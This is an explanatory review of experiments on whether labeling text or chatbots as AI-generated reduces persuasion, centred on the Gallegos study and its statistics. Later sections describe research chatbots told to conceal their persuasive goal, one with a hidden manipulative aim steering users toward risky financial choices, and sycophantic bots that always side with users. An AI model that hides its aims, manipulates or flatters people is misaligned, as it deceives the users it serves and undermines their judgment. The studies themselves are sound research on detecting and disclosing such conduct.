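# Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effect

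## Why would an AI label be expected to change how persuasive a message is?

In a 2024 survey experiment, readers told that an AI had written a policy message changed their opinions about as much as readers told nothing about its author. The difference was not statistically significant (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*).

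An AI label is a notice that an AI produced a message, or that the reader's conversation partner is an AI. The AI is usually a large language model (LLM), like the one behind ChatGPT, which writes text in response to an instruction called a prompt. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have adopted or proposed rules that require such labels, partly because they hope people will read labeled text more critically. Whether a label also makes the text less persuasive depends a good deal on what researchers measure.

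### How researchers measure persuasion

A typical experiment begins by asking people how strongly they support some policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns some of them to read a message in favor of the policy and others, the control group, to read something irrelevant, such as a short history of skiing. Then everyone rates the policy again. The persuasive effect is the change in a person's support for a position after reading a message or holding a conversation. Researchers usually report the average change among people who read the message, compared with the control group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so any later difference between them comes from either the message or chance.

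To study a label, researchers give two groups the same message. One group sees the label, and the other, in the no-label condition, is told nothing about the author. The label's effect is the difference between the message's persuasive effects on the two groups, and such differences are hard to detect. If a message moves readers by 4 points and the label halves that effect, the groups end up only 2 points apart. Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many participants.

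Perceived credibility is how accurate or trustworthy people say a message is. It can change even when their opinion on the issue does not. A reader who learns that a chatbot wrote a text may find it less credible, but still learn facts from it and move closer to its conclusion.

Any experiment on a sample of people yields an estimate with some error, which a 95% confidence interval expresses as a range. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Researchers conventionally call an effect statistically significant when this interval excludes zero.

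A nonsignificant result does not show that an effect is small, because the confidence interval may include sizable effects as well as zero. In a small study, it nearly always does. Showing that an effect is small requires an equivalence test. Researchers set a bound, ideally the smallest effect that would matter in practice, and test whether the data rule out effects that large in either direction. A study with few participants will rarely pass this test if the bound is tight, even though it can easily find "no significant difference."

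### AI-written text does persuade

A label can only weaken a message that would otherwise have some effect. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) showed that short political texts written by AI can persuade people. They ran three experiments with 4,829 American participants in November and December 2022, using OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For the first experiment, GPT-3 wrote 50 messages of about 200 words supporting a smoking ban in public places. People recruited online wrote another 50 from the same instruction, with a $100 bonus for the most persuasive. The second experiment repeated the comparison for a ban on assault weapons, a far more divisive subject. The third tested only AI messages, on four other policies, including a carbon tax and automatic voter registration.

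Compared with the control group, readers of the AI messages moved 3.62 points toward the smoking ban (95% confidence interval 1.92 to 5.32), 1.81 points toward the weapons ban (0.69 to 2.93) and 3.15 points toward the policies in the third experiment (2.31 to 3.99). Readers of the human-written messages moved 3.36 and 2.35 points in the two experiments that included them. The shifts are small, as is usual in research on political persuasion, but none of the confidence intervals includes zero.

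The comparison between AI and human authors illustrates the statistical point above. On the smoking ban, the AI messages did better by 0.26 points, with an interval from −1.60 to 2.12, which is not a significant difference. But the interval also includes an AI advantage of 2 points, more than half of the AI messages' total effect. The data would pass an equivalence test with a bound of 3 points but fail one with a bound of 1 point. Bai and colleagues also reported Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no difference" and "some difference", and these favored no difference by more than 20 to 1 in both experiments. This is better evidence than a non-significant result alone, although a Bayes factor depends on how large the analyst assumes any difference would be.

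Hardly any of these readers suspected that an AI had written the message. In the weapons experiment, researchers asked those who had read an AI message who had most likely written it, and 94.4% chose an author other than AI. The effects were therefore measured on AI text that people took for human text, a mistake that a label is supposed to prevent.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared LLMs with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favor of the models, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. Hölbling and colleagues rightly concluded that there was "insufficient evidence for a difference". About three-quarters of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling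 error. Two of the 12 estimates were based on ratings of how effective a message seemed, not on measured opinion change. The newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is old by today's standards.

Newer models are now more persuasive than people, especially in conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved them 52% more. The best of the eight persuasion strategies they tried was telling the model to supply facts and evidence, which changed opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. More than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. The methods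 that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with actual campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models. One of the policies was in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status. Chatting with a model that argued for it raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points over a placebo group, and watching a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. These are shares of people, so they can't be compared directly with shifts on a 0–100 scale. The chats and videos differed in format as well as author, since the typical chat ran to seven turns and some 600 words from the chatbot, but the comparison does show what a campaign could gain by switching from videos to chatbots.

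The two teams disagree about the role of facts. Chen and colleagues used the same fact-heavy instruction and found no overall benefit. It made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive and the GPT models markedly less so. This disagreement matters for labels because a text that persuades through checkable facts should depend less on who wrote it than a text that relies on the reader's trust.

In the most recent comparison, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI also beat experts. It moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters who had chosen the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. When the researchers held the AI to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points right after the conversation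 to 1.9 points five to ten months later. A label would be the most direct way to show people that an argument is AI-generated, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention that people could come to dismiss arguments they recognize as AI-generated. This might limit AI persuasion in future, though they consider the evidence for it weak so far.

### Why a label might weaken a message

Standard theories of persuasion, as Hölbling and colleagues summarize them, give some reason to expect an AI label to make a message less persuasive. According to one, people judge a message either by working through its arguments or by relying on shortcuts, such as how trustworthy the source seems. According to another, people who recognize an attempt to persuade them may start to resist it. An AI label could serve as a shortcut for judging the message unfavorably, or it could put the reader on guard. The same theories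 also imply that readers who are already weighing the arguments would rely less on the label.

Plenty of evidence shows that people rate AI-written text lower once they know its origin. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (2025) cites a case in which readers who did not know the sources rated AI-written vaccination messages above those from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, while readers who knew the sources preferred the agency's messages.

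The clearest example comes from *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), which reports two experiments on news headlines with 4,976 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first, from 2023, Americans saw 16 headlines in the style of Facebook posts, half of them true and half false. For each story, some participants saw the original headline and others saw a version written by ChatGPT. Half of the participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and the other half rated how likely they would be to share them, both on six-point scales.

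Labeling the AI-written headlines lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.21 points (interval 0.08 to 0.33). Willingness to share them fell by 0.12 points, which was not significant. Human-written headlines mislabeled as AI-generated also received lower ratings, so participants were reacting to the label and not to the text. Without labels, they had rated the AI versions slightly more accurate than the originals. The label's effect was modest, averaging 2.66 percentage points across both kinds of rating, compared with 9.33 for a label marking a headline as false.

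In the second experiment, Altay and Gilardi looked for the reason by telling some participants that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had polished the style, and others that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. The label had no detectable effect with the milder definition, but with the stronger one it had about the same effect as a label with no explanation. This suggests that people who see an unexplained "AI-generated" label assume no human was involved.

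This carries over fairly directly to persuasion when the message is a headline, because rating a factual claim as accurate is more or less the same as believing it. Similarly, *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) reports two experiments in which labels reduced belief in the claims that AI-generated pictures implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Arguments are different. A label takes away a picture's value as evidence that something happened, but the reasons in an argument for a carbon tax stay the same when readers learn that an AI wrote it.

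### Why a label might strengthen a message

An AI label could also be expected to make a message more persuasive. Zakary Tormala, a professor of marketing at Stanford, explains in Walsh (2025), *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, that when someone from the other side argues with us, we assume that the person is uninformed, biased and out to win, and we stop listening. People tend to see AI as knowledgeable and without a stake in the matter. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026) also offers the theory that people resist correction from another person because it threatens their standing, whereas few worry about losing face in front of a computer.

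Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, tested the idea in four experiments with 2,116 participants. In each experiment, everyone read the same message arguing against their own position, and only the stated source varied. On universal healthcare, participants who believed the message came from ChatGPT rated the source as less biased (4.14 versus 4.64), more informative (6.16 versus 5.30) and less intent on persuading them (5.17 versus 5.59) than those who believed it came from another participant. ChatGPT was still rated better on all three measures when the supposed human was an expert on the topic, and the gap in perceived intent to persuade grew (5.26 versus 6.54). In a later experiment on vaccination, participants were more open to the opposing view when they thought the message came from Google's chatbot Bard than when they thought it came from a social media influencer.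 In another, on gun control, participants who thought the message came from an AI felt somewhat warmer toward people on the other side than those who thought it came from an advocacy group.

These results do not show that an AI label makes a message more persuasive than no label. Lu and colleagues compared AI with named human sources, including influencers and advocacy groups, which many readers already distrust, so the AI may have looked good mainly by comparison. They mostly measured openness to the other side and impressions of the source, and they describe their evidence on attitude change as preliminary.

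### Many ratings, few measured opinions

Most research before the 2024 experiment has the same limitation. As Gallegos and colleagues describe it, earlier studies had either measured how persuasive unlabeled AI text is or asked people what they thought of labeled text. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) that now extends to October 2025, reports that people are often more skeptical of AI content when it is labeled. But many of its examples concern how competent the source seemed, how good the text seemed or which of two arguments readers preferred. Noels and colleagues class such measures as proxies, which may suggest persuasion but cannot establish that anyone changed their mind.

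The proxies also don't always predict what people do with a message. In one experiment in the survey, learning that an AI had written a piece of advice lowered participants' opinion of the source's competence but didn't change their rating of the advice or their willingness to use it. Similarly, in research on political messages written by people, the messages that readers rated more highly did not necessarily change their opinions more. To measure a label's effect on persuasion, researchers had to ask people for their views on the issue before and after reading, with and without the label.

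## What did the Gallegos experiment do, and how much does its result rule out?

Gallegos and colleagues took these measurements in a short online survey. On July 1 and 2, 2024, they recruited 1,725 US residents through Prolific, a paid-survey website for research, and they analyzed the answers of 1,601. The first version of the paper, *AI-Generated Content and Public Persuasion* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2024), appeared at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS. A preprint followed in April 2025 and the journal article in February 2026, both with the same main finding.

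### Four messages and three descriptions of the author

Each participant considered one of four policy claims: that geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to limit global warming) is too risky to consider, that drug imports endanger safety controls and the domestic drug industry, that colleges should pay their athletes salaries, or that social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts. The researchers drew the four at random from the AI company Anthropic's collection of claims on 28 topics about which people may not have settled views. They wanted topics on which a message could change minds. In Stanford HAI's policy brief on the experiment, *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), they explain that little-discussed issues are less likely to touch deeply held views.

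OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one message of about 100 words for each claim. The prompt asked for two real data sources and a real quotation from an expert, and the researchers corrected factual errors by hand. The message about college athletes cites $18.9 billion in college sports revenue for 2019 and a study that put the market value of an average college football player at $178,000 a year. It also quotes Jay Bilas, a former Duke basketball player and ESPN analyst, who argues that limiting athletes' pay is no more justified than limiting their coaches' pay.

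Participants first rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100. The survey then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. It told the AI-label group that they would receive information "generated by an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", and that the researchers had collected opinions from several such models. Participants in this group picked a model numbered from 1 to 10, and the message appeared under that number. The human-label group picked a numbered "policy expert" instead. The no-label group picked a numbered message and learned nothing about its author. These choices did not affect the text, since everyone with the same policy read the same message.

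After confirming that they had read the message carefully, participants rated the claim again, with their earlier answer on the screen. They also rated their confidence in that answer, the accuracy of the message and their willingness to share it. By then, the AI-label group had seen the label twice and had been required to act on it once. Few notices on real websites are this hard to overlook, so inattention probably doesn't explain the result.

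### The three groups moved about equally

Average support for the claims rose by 9.74 points. The table gives the averages for each group, all on scales from 0 to 100.

| | AI label | Human label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in support | 9.44 | 10.73 | 9.35 |
| Change in confidence | 7.96 | 8.29 | 6.79 |
| Perceived accuracy | 63.49 | 64.75 | 63.86 |
| Willingness to share | 43.93 | 45.66 | 45.61 |

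Gallegos and colleagues compared the groups with a regression that predicts each person's final rating from the first rating, the policy and the label. This corrects for chance differences in where the groups started, so its estimates differ a little from simple subtraction. Readers who saw the AI label ended up 0.11 points higher than readers who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points lower than readers who saw the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). Neither difference is statistically significant, nor is any difference between the groups in confidence, accuracy or sharing.

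The accuracy result is a little surprising, since Altay and Gilardi had found that AI labels made headlines seem less accurate. Here the AI label lowered perceived accuracy by only 0.35 points compared with no label (−2.67 to 1.96). The experiment detected no effect of the label on either readers' trust in the message or how much it persuaded them, so it is not an example of readers being persuaded by a text they distrusted.

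### Most participants accepted the label

Near the end of the survey, participants answered a manipulation check on whether a human or an AI had written the message. Gallegos and colleagues report that 94.6% of the AI-label group and 89.3% of the human-label group believed their labels, or 92.0% across the two groups. The preprint's abstract wrongly gave 94.6% for both.

These figures come from a somewhat lenient check of whether participants believed what they were told about the author. Participants passed if they named the author the survey had given them or said they had not wondered about the author before being asked. Someone who read the AI-labeled text and answered "possibly human-written" could therefore still be counted as believing the label.

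In the no-label condition, 39% of participants thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Because nearly a third already suspected an AI author, comparing this group with the AI-label group does not cleanly measure how belief in an AI author affects persuasion. It is still the right comparison for a lawmaker, because a labeling law would add labels to AI text whose origin some readers already suspect. Gallegos and colleagues also prefer this baseline, arguing that human-written text would carry no label under most proposals. It might fit less well once labels are common and readers start to take a missing label as a sign of a human author.

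### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

The policy brief for Stanford HAI refers to the labels' "inability to affect persuasiveness", which misreads a non-significant result as showing no effect. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) ranks this misreading among the most widespread in the scientific literature. Gallegos and colleagues do not report an equivalence test in the article, but their numbers are enough to calculate one.

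The 95% interval for the AI label's effect, compared with no label, extends to a loss of 1.73 points. The message moved the no-label group by 9.35 points, so the interval excludes reductions of more than about a fifth of the message's effect. A reduction of a tenth, a little under 1 point, is well inside the interval, as is an increase of a fifth.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) explains that an equivalence test at the usual 5% level uses the narrower 90% interval. The standard error, a measure of the chance error in the estimate, is 0.94 points, so the 90% interval is 0.11 ± 1.645 × 0.94, or −1.44 to 1.66. The result would pass with bounds of ±2 points and fail with bounds of ±1.5.

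Researchers should choose the bound before they see the data, though, and nobody did so here. The nearest substitute comes from the sample-size calculation, in which Gallegos and colleagues planned to recruit 1,500 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the AI and human labels. The comparison with no label easily passes at 3 points, and also at the 3.7 points that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set in advance for a later experiment (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). But 3 points is almost a third of the message's effect, and a label that reduced the effect by that much would be well worth having.

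The experiment does not rule out small effects. With a standard error of 0.94, a true loss of 1 point would be statistically significant less than one time in five. Detecting a loss that size 80% of the time would take roughly 11,000 participants. Gallegos and colleagues concede that they may have missed a small difference and that small differences can matter when messages reach large populations. They still call the effect compared with no label "clearly null", which is too strong for effects below about 1.5 points.

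The "fifth" also depends on what counts as the message's effect. Every group in this experiment received a persuasive message, so 9.35 points is a before–after change, and part of it may not come from the arguments. Some participants may have guessed that the researchers hoped for a change and answered accordingly. Bai and colleagues included a control group, and the change among people who read their AI messages was only 1.8 to 3.6 points larger than in that group. They used better-known policies and older models, so a larger effect is plausible here. But if the messages' true effect were 4 points, a loss of 1.73 points would be more than two-fifths of it.

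The limit in points is more reliable than the limit as a share, because random assignment should have spread any such influences about equally across the three groups.

People who are asked the same question twice may change their answer less because they want to look consistent. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six classic survey experiments with and without a first measurement, on 13,163 Americans. The first measurement made the effects slightly smaller but the estimates much more precise, and they recommend including it in most cases. The Gallegos survey also showed people their earlier answer, which might strengthen their wish to look consistent.

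### The gap between AI and human labels is less settled

A real difference is harder to rule out in the comparison with the human label, where the 95% interval extends to a loss of 2.89 points, over a quarter of the human-label group's shift. As planned in advance, Gallegos and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the people who failed the manipulation check. Among the remaining 1,515 participants, the AI-label group shifted 1.82 points less than the human-label group (−3.74 to 0.10). The p-value was 0.063, so a gap at least this large would appear in about 6% of such experiments if the labels made no difference. The estimated difference between the AI label and no label barely changed, at −0.09 points (−1.96 to 1.78).

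The full-sample result is more reliable than the filtered one, which covers only people who accepted what they were told about who wrote the text. The filter removed 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group. People who doubted that a human expert had written the text may have been more skeptical in general, and therefore harder to persuade. If so, dropping them would raise the human-label group's average and widen the gap even if the labels had no effect. But even the full sample can't show whether a gap of 1 or 2 points exists.

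If the gap between the human and AI labels is real, it may come more from the appeal of a human expert than from any dislike of AI. In the full sample, the human label did 1.16 points better than no label (−0.69 to 3.00), while the AI label and no label had nearly the same effect. The human label would then provide a benefit that both AI-labeled and unlabeled messages lack.

Gallegos and colleagues also looked for differences by political party, knowledge of the topic, experience with AI, education and age. Only age produced a significant result. Among participants above the median age, the AI label did 3.13 points worse than the human label (−5.80 to −0.46; p = 0.044 after correction for multiple tests). They conclude that older people are more likely to react negatively to AI-labeled content than to human-labeled content.

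The evidence that the label's effect depends on age is weak. A significant result among older participants and a non-significant one among younger participants do not show that the two groups differ. The interaction between label and age tests this directly, and it was not significant (p = 0.073). Compared with no label, the AI label's estimated effect among older participants was −1.36 points, with an interval from −4.01 to 1.29. More than half of the 3.13-point difference therefore comes from older participants' stronger response to messages labeled as written by a human expert.

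The correction is also mild, since it accounts only for the two age groups. The five characteristics make twelve subgroups, and the same correction across all twelve gives a p-value of about 0.23. With that many subgroups, some odd results are likely. For example, Republicans moved 4.70 points more with the AI label than with no label, while Democrats moved 2.85 points less with the AI label than with the human one. Neither difference remains statistically significant after even the milder correction.

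### What the design leaves open

The word "expert" is the biggest obstacle to applying the result to real labels, which usually say only that an AI produced the content. Gallegos and colleagues reply that AI companies describe their models in such terms, and that both labels in the experiment contained the word. The shared wording helps when comparing the AI label with the human label, but the comparison that matters for policy is between the AI label and no label. Because the no-label group read nothing about expertise, the word "expert" could have made the AI-labeled message more persuasive and hidden a loss of persuasion caused by the word "AI".

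The human label gives a rough idea of how large that bonus might be, since "policy expert" gained only about 1 point over no label. Gallegos and colleagues suspect that readers may discount claims of expertise when the expert is an AI. If so, the bonus would be even smaller and could offset only a small penalty. This is a guess based on an uncertain estimate. Testing an AI label without the claim of expertise takes a separate experiment, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr later ran with a chatbot.

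Each message also relied on statistics and a quotation, and Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that such texts may persuade regardless of who wrote them. They expect labels to weaken personal or individually targeted appeals more. They defend using factual messages by arguing that AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from its factual style, though Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from telling models to rely on facts. The hand correction also limits how far the result applies, because nobody checks most AI text before it reaches readers, and a warning about the author would be most useful when the facts are wrong.

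The researchers chose topics on which people had weak opinions, which made any effect of a label easier to detect. The result may not carry over to topics like abortion or gun control, where people with firm views might use an AI label as an excuse to dismiss an argument they dislike.

The experiment also used only four messages, one for each policy area. Gallegos and colleagues varied the area to check that the result was not peculiar to one subject. The confidence intervals include uncertainty from the sampling of people but not from the choice of messages, so the range of plausible label effects must be wider for AI-written policy messages in general.

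The participants were more educated and more Democratic than the country as a whole. About 58% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 49% were Democrats, compared with 20% who were Republicans. Gallegos and colleagues note that people on Prolific are relatively familiar with AI text, which they think makes the sample a better guide to the near future but less informative about people who don't know AI. Experience with AI tools made little difference to the label's effect. Compared with no label, the AI label had an effect of −0.20 points among participants with less experience and 0.44 points among those with more, and neither effect was significant. But only 1.4% of participants had never heard of such tools, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about people for whom AI is new.

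Attitudes toward AI may also have changed since July 2024, as Gallegos and colleagues expected when they called for later replications. Each participant read one message and gave an opinion immediately afterward. To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers deliberately left out any named author, institution or platform. Because each participant read only one message, the experiment couldn't show whether people who see AI labels every day learn to distrust labeled text or stop noticing the labels.

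## What have other experiments on disclosure found?

Other researchers have tested AI labels on chatbots and a news article, and in attempts to change beliefs that people hold more firmly than their views on drug imports. Most found that the label alone had little effect on persuasion. The main exceptions are experiments in which people believed they were talking to a human or learned the chatbot's purpose.

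### Chatbots and news articles with an AI label

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against the belief in a two-round chat. Some of the 955 participants thought they were talking to an AI, and others to an "expert". On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. The label made no significant difference, and neither did giving the chatbot a more human style.

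Some participants in the expert group may not have assumed the expert was human. In comments at the end, only 45% of the group clearly described a human, while 21% suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 to 1 in favor of no effect. But this compares two models that differ in six terms, including the chatbot's style and all the interactions, so it does not give the odds against an effect of the label alone.

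*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports the largest test of disclosure on written text. In mid-2024, 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income on a page that looked like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. The sample came from randomly selected addresses, so it included many people who knew little about AI, a group nearly absent from the Gallegos experiment.

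The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced interest in learning more about the policy. Support for basic income fell by 0.02 points, which was not significant (p = 0.616). The 95% interval calculated from the p-value runs from a loss of about 2.7% of the scale to a gain of 1.6%, so any effect on support was probably small.

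Wang and colleagues could not measure how much persuasion there was for the label to weaken, because everyone read an article and reported their support only afterward. They also point out that many people's views on basic income follow from their politics. The accuracy penalty was smaller among participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, which suggests that it came partly from unfamiliarity and might shrink as people get used to AI-generated text.

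### When people think they are talking to a human

Ballot and colleagues report the strongest contrary evidence in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They recruited people in the US and the UK with negative attitudes toward the COVID-19 vaccine, and each described a conspiracy theory about the disease. Claude Sonnet 4 then argued against it for three rounds. One group knew they were talking to an AI. Another believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the researchers made this believable with typing delays, spelling mistakes and "office hours".

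Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points with the AI label and about 13 with the human label, a difference of 5.88 points (95% interval 2.58 to 9.17). Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite because they expected people to be less defensive with a machine. Participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and as a greater threat to their freedom to decide for themselves. This conflicts with the earlier finding by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek that people see AI sources as less biased than human ones.

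The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers excluded 87 people from the human-label group, nearly a third of it, who doubted that they were talking to a human. The AI-label group had no such filter. The roughly 180 people who remained in the human-label group may have been more trusting, and so easier to persuade. Ballot and colleagues found that those excluded had similar ages, education and initial beliefs, but they did not measure gullibility. The gap would have been about 4 points if the 87 had moved by 7 points, like the AI-label group, and less than 2 if they had not moved at all.

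Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues. People may be warier of AI on health, where mistakes affect them personally, and distrust of chatbots may have grown between the two experiments. Both are plausible, but the experiments differed in topic and date, so comparing them can't show which mattered, if either did.

The experiment also can't show whether the AI label reduced persuasion, because nobody discussed their conspiracy theory with an unlabeled chatbot. The control group talked to a chatbot about the fire department. The human label may have increased persuasion, or the AI label may have reduced it.

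A Chinese health experiment using written messages included a group that was given no source. In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed 543 people a false claim that pregnant women should avoid the flu vaccine, followed by a correction. Readers believed the corrected claim more when the correction came from the national health authority than when it came from the chatbot DeepSeek or from no stated source. Belief was about the same in the DeepSeek and no-source groups. The AI label lowered belief by an estimated 0.10 points on a seven-point scale, but the interval extends to a reduction of 0.37, about 6% of the scale, so a moderate reduction remains possible.

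*Artificial Influence?*, a 2025 preprint by Natasha Goel and colleagues, also found an advantage for a supposed human expert. Its 1,690 American participants each held at least one false or unsupported belief and talked to GPT-4o for up to five rounds. They thought their partner was either ChatGPT, a human expert on the topic, or another survey respondent who disagreed with them. All three labels reduced participants' certainty, but only the expert label did significantly better than the fellow-respondent label. Goel (2025) concludes in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* that the ChatGPT label neither helped nor hindered persuasion. That reading is reasonable, but this experiment also had no unlabeled group.

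Some evidence suggests that AI labels can reduce persuasion. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made health corrections less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset the effect. It is unclear from the review whether Ji and Zhang measured changes in belief or only ratings of the message.

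### Telling people what the chatbot wants

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested both a plain AI label and a fuller disclosure in the same experiment. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that presented itself as outreach from a political campaign. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers took the prompt and the policies from earlier work by Hackenburg and colleagues, choosing policies on which chatbots had been especially persuasive.

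Participants in the no-label condition saw an ordinary chat window. A second group had to view a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, and then saw a banner above and below the chat. A third group saw the same badge with an intent disclosure, a notice of what the chatbot was trying to make them believe. The notice began, "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion," and named the position the chatbot would defend. It also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal, and warned that the chatbot would use facts and expert opinions to persuade.

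Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no label, 13.1 points with the EU label and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure.

After statistical adjustment, the difference between the EU label and no label was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. This passes the equivalence test that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had planned in advance, which had a bound of ±3.7 points. That bound is fairly wide, at almost 30% of the chatbot's effect, but the interval is narrower, so the label probably did not reduce the effect by more than about a sixth. The label also did not contain the word "expert", which had complicated the result of Gallegos and colleagues.

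The label may have failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In all three groups, 98–99% said afterward that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the no-label group mistakenly remembered seeing a label.

The intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.83 points compared with the EU label (95% interval 4.40 to 9.26). Participants who saw it wrote slightly more messages than the no-label group, so they were not simply rushing through the chat. They rated the chatbot as more manipulative and about 5 points colder, and they reported silently arguing with it more. Their anger did not rise significantly. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favored stronger penalties for it.

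Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain this with Friestad and Wright's 1994 persuasion knowledge model, in which people learn over time how others try to influence them and use this knowledge when they notice an attempt. A disclosure should therefore matter most when it reveals a motive they had not seen. Participants who read the intent disclosure were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. But the researchers measured this awareness after the change in opinion, so they could not show that it caused the resistance.

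The experiment also can't show which part of the disclosure worked. Learning that a chatbot was instructed to conceal its goal may put people off more than learning the goal itself. Some participants may have guessed that the researchers expected them to resist. The effect may fade if people see such notices every day.

### Does disclosure work when it reveals a purpose?

Three other experiments test this idea. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an intent disclosure. In it, 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone with a question about money toward risky decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative, and from then on they saw tags on replies that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on a reply highlighted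 the relevant phrase and explained the tactic and the hidden motive behind it.

Without these notices, participants moved 15.3 points toward the belief the chatbot was promoting. With them, they moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. This effect is larger than the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found, but the tool also pointed to particular sentences and explained why they might mislead.

Such a tool would be hard to build for real chatbots. The researchers had the chatbot choose a tactic and motive before each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. When they tried to detect tactics from the text alone, their automatic classifier hardly agreed with human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. The result therefore shows the effect that exposing tactics and motives can have when the system's plans are known.

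A warning can also reduce persuasion without saying that the AI will try to persuade. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans chat with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the view most economists share. Before the chat, some participants read that its training data favored the party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning added true details about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chosen to make him look like a supporter of that party.

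The stronger warning reduced the change in belief by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%) and the milder one by 23% (9% to 35%). Both reduced it significantly more than a general notice that AI systems can be biased. People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, much like those who read the intent disclosure. But here the chatbot was correcting mistakes and had instructions to be truthful, so the warning helped people keep a misconception.

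Warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, had less effect. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner identifying the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect on anything the study measured. Another banner added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective. But participants remained about as convinced that they were right and about as willing to apologize or make amends.

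This result is less firm than the title suggests. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest effect worth caring about. For participants' belief that they were right, the intervals for the two warnings extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, so the data do not rule out a useful effect. Every participant also talked to a flattering chatbot, so the experiment could not measure how much the flattery influenced them in the first place.

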